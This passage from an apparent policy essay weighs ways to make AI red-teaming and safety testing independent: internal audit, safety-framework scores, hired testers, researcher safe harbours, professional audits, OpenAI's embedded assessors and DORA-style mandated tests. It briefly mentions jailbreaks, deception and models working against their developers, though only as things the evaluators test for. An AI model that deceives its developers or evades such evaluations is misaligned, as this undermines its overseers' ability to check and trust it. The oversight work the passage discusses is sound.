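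Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise a bad practice. An accountant who has never seen a jailbreak would not notice that a red team had tested only old ones. The board may also want the launch as much as the executives do.

Few AI companies have committed to anything like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven companies scored 0% on the involvement of internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. The median for risk governance as a whole was 20%.

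A company that copied the best governance practice found in any of the 12 frameworks would score 75%. Governance has the largest gap between typical and best practice in the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can borrow governance methods from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so, governance is one of the easier things to improve. The scores measure companies' written promises. Some companies may have internal auditors whom their frameworks don't mention, and a company that promises an audit may do it badly.

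In the *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven outside experts grade companies on public evidence and the companies' survey answers. Two of its six subjects are relevant here. "Risk assessment" includes testing by outsiders before release and independent review of the company's own tests. "Governance and accountability" covers company structure and whistleblower protection.

| Company | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability |
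|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− |
| xAI | D− | F |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | F | F |

Both grades measure more than outside audit. In its comments, the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, recommends an independent audit and an executive risk officer at Google DeepMind, and urges Meta to set up a way to audit its framework. It finds that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so a company might question its choice of standards. The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, before the summer's break-ins and the programmes that followed.

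### Outside testers for hire

Outside testers did not build the product, so they don't share its builders' assumptions about how people will use it. They have often found flaws that a developer's staff missed. They can also bring skills that would be expensive to keep on the payroll all year.

Developers can give hired testers considerable freedom. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods to a particular capability or risk. This gives the testers some control over scope, often an internal team's weakest point. But the developer still decides when the testers get the model and which version they get.

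Financial dependence is harder to fix. A firm that delivers bad news just before a launch may worry about its next contract. To reduce that worry, the developer can pay the same fee whatever the result, sign multi-year contracts, and publish the terms. An industry fund that assigned testers to companies would make them depend even less on the developer, though someone would have to decide who runs the fund.

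The cost of outside testing is a serious objection for small companies. A leading developer can afford several outside teams, but a company with ten employees that builds a booking assistant on someone else's model might spend more on the test than it earns from the product in its first months. It may get more security from fixing known problems and buying a short outside test of the riskiest feature.

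### Researchers whom nobody hired

An independent researcher can choose the target and publish the result without the developer's permission, but the developer can close the researcher's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that companies' terms of service discourage good-faith testing because the prompts a researcher writes to find flaws look much like the misuse those terms forbid. Some researchers therefore avoid the work or keep quiet about what they find.

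Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers for good-faith safety work that follows agreed disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would protect these researchers from losing their accounts. Companies already run programmes that give selected researchers access, but Longpre and colleagues consider these a poor substitute because the company chooses who gets in.

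*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper by Longpre and a larger group, adds practical proposals: standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a way to pass a report to every developer whose system might have the same problem. Sharing reports between developers is especially useful for jailbreaks, which often work on more than one company's models.

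Criminals could claim the protection of a safe harbour by calling themselves researchers. A company that sees someone asking for malware can't easily tell whether that person is a researcher or a criminal, so a promise never to suspend a researcher's account would be reckless. Rules can help, for example by requiring researchers to register in advance, stay away from other people's data and report a flaw before publishing it. Even with a safe harbour, researchers would have only the same access as any customer, so they could not test a model before its release or see how it behaves without safeguards.

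It is still one of the cheapest remedies. A developer mostly has to change its terms and reply to the messages it receives, and it gains testers it doesn't pay or direct.

### Professional audits

Auditors need more access than a developer's customers have, and more independence than its contractors have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, describes outside auditors who would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", the lowest of which involves an audit of particular systems over a limited time. At the highest level, verification would be continuous and would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

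Such an audit would check a red team's work, not replace it. If a company said its staff had spent 20 days attacking a model and found no universal jailbreak, the auditors could read the logs, interview the testers and repeat a sample of the attacks. They could also ask what the staff had wanted to test but had not been allowed to. The public would see the auditors' conclusion but not the attacks.

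Financial auditing is the best answer to the argument from secrecy. Accountants read confidential contracts and publish an opinion on the accounts, and an AI auditor could do much the same.

But accounting also shows what can go wrong when the client pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from auditing it in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it, mostly consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Rules that stop an AI auditor from selling other services to the same developer would remove one temptation to go easy on that developer, but the audit fee would remain another.

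There are also too few auditors. Someone who can judge whether a test of biological misuse was any good could usually earn more at an AI company, and auditing has few settled standards for a newcomer to learn. If governments demanded thorough audits of every developer next year, many companies would probably be audited by people who had never attacked a model and were just following a checklist.

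### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to bringing in independent evaluators with "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. He also included them among five principles for future legislation, along with requirements for risk assessment and for testing and auditing.

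An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training instead of first seeing it a week before launch, and can learn things that nobody thought to document. The developer's employees "tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one agreement in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will have staff at OpenAI for six weeks from early December to review the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. The agreement looks different depending on which kind of independence one examines:

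- **Payment.** Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, devices and workspace.
- **Scope.** OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
- **Release.** The published terms do not mention any power to delay one.
- **Publication.** Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

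Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. This gives an outside group access to the board much like the access Schuett wants for internal auditors.

The other three agreements differ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months to examine, among other claims, whether strong red-teaming gets models to work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

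METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Von Arx objects that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships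 over time.

The critics are right about the wording. Transluce itself says that its access is not "employee-level", and OpenAI keeps enough control over access and publication that the work is not fully independent. But readers will learn what the evaluators asked for and didn't get, which they usually can't learn from a company's own account. If Transluce reports that OpenAI refused it the transcripts behind an impressive score, readers will know to trust the score less.

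Two risks would remain even with much better access. People who share an office with a company's staff for months may come to see its problems as the staff do, especially if they hope to work there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols, which should help. The other risk is that a few organisations do most of this work. METR and Apollo need access to several leading laboratories, so they could lose a large part of what they study if they fell out with one. METR has nevertheless published findings that were uncomfortable for its hosts, including a report in November on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up developing new models.

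### Tests required by law

All of these remedies depend on the developer's consent. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues that relying on consent is no longer good enough for the most advanced models. It calls for rigorous testing by the developer, assessment by qualified third parties, and government tests for the most serious risks. It would make the government tests mandatory before the release of models that define the frontier.

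The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reaches a similar view of the problem in the United Kingdom in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praises AISI but notes that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's. The committee lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of independent verification, of legal powers to obtain models or halt deployment, and of sufficient protection for whistleblowers.

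A company could not dismiss a government tester with such powers, set its budget or refuse it access, and the tester could stop a release. An internal team can't get that independence and authority from its employer. The government tester might also have secret information about weapons or foreign hackers that no private tester could use.

Such powers can also do damage when officials misjudge a flaw. The US government's export-control order in June kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days over a jailbreak that Anthropic considers minor. If Anthropic is right, the order took away a tool that hundreds of companies relied on and added very little safety. A mandatory test therefore needs published criteria, a deadline for the government to respond and a way to appeal.

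Governments need expertise too, and the committee warns that the UK government can't manage AI safety without assembling the right skills. It also notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. A British law could keep a model off the British market, but it could less easily stop an American company from using an untested model internally or a Chinese company from publishing the model's weights.

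Opponents of mandatory testing also warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules or the regulator to serve its own interests. A large company can afford a three-month test that would ruin a smaller rival. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought this accusation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but asks why the industry should police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow it.

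The suspicion is reasonable. Microsoft wants governments to build on existing industry practices and bring in the industry's expertise "from the start". It also says governments should keep authority over the requirements and important decisions. But officials who depend on companies to explain the technology may find it hard to overrule them.

The risk of regulatory capture is a strong reason not to let a few large companies write the test, but a weaker reason to have no test, because a developer that tests only itself already controls the rules, the testers and the result. Requiring the test only for the few most capable models would also exempt most small companies, at least until they built such a model.

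### The precedent from European finance

European financial law already sets rules on when an institution's own staff may act as its red team. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and many other financial firms. Its general rule requires "independent parties", either internal or external, to carry out security tests. A firm that uses its own staff must give them enough resources and avoid conflicts of interest while they design and carry out the test.

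DORA is stricter about threat-led penetration tests, which are red-team exercises that imitate real attackers against systems in live use. Only firms that the authorities select have to do them, normally at least once every three years. The firm proposes which critical functions to include, and the authority has to validate the scope. Internal testers are allowed on three conditions:

1. The authority has approved their use.
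2. The authority has verified that the firm has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest.
3. The threat intelligence, meaning the research on who might attack and how, comes from outside the firm.

Even then, the firm must bring in external testers for every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use external testers every time.

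An insurer that tests in 2026, 2029 and 2032 could, with the authority's approval, use its own staff for the first two tests, but would have to use outsiders for the third. If the pattern continued, its outside tests would be nine years apart. One of the largest banks on the same timetable would have had three outside tests by 2032.

After each test, the authority receives a summary of the findings and the plan for fixing them, and confirms that the test met the requirements. The public still normally sees none of this, and the firm still pays the external testers. DORA protects independence mainly by giving a public body a say in the scope of the test and the choice of testers.

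Several of these rules would suit AI. A regulator could check an internal red team's resources and reporting line before accepting its results. Outside specialists could write the threat model even if employees carried out the attacks, which would make it harder for a company to test only for dangers it had already thought of. The stricter rule for the largest banks also fits the G7's principle that effort should match risk.

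Testing every three years, as DORA requires, would miss most AI models, because an AI company can replace its best model within months, while a bank's main systems may last for decades. It would make more sense to require outside testers for every third major release, which would mean twice a year for a developer with a major release every two months. The tests would also have to come before release, whereas DORA's exercises attack systems that customers already use. Financial supervisors can also draw on an established market of penetration testers, which AI regulators don't yet have.

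In Europe, this kind of rotation would be a step backwards for the most capable models, because signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have already agreed to use independent evaluators for each new model, with limited exceptions. It would be more useful for companies not covered by such a rule. The travel company, which planned a human red-team exercise every three months, could give every third one to outsiders and run the rest with its own staff. Outsiders would then attack its assistant about every nine months.
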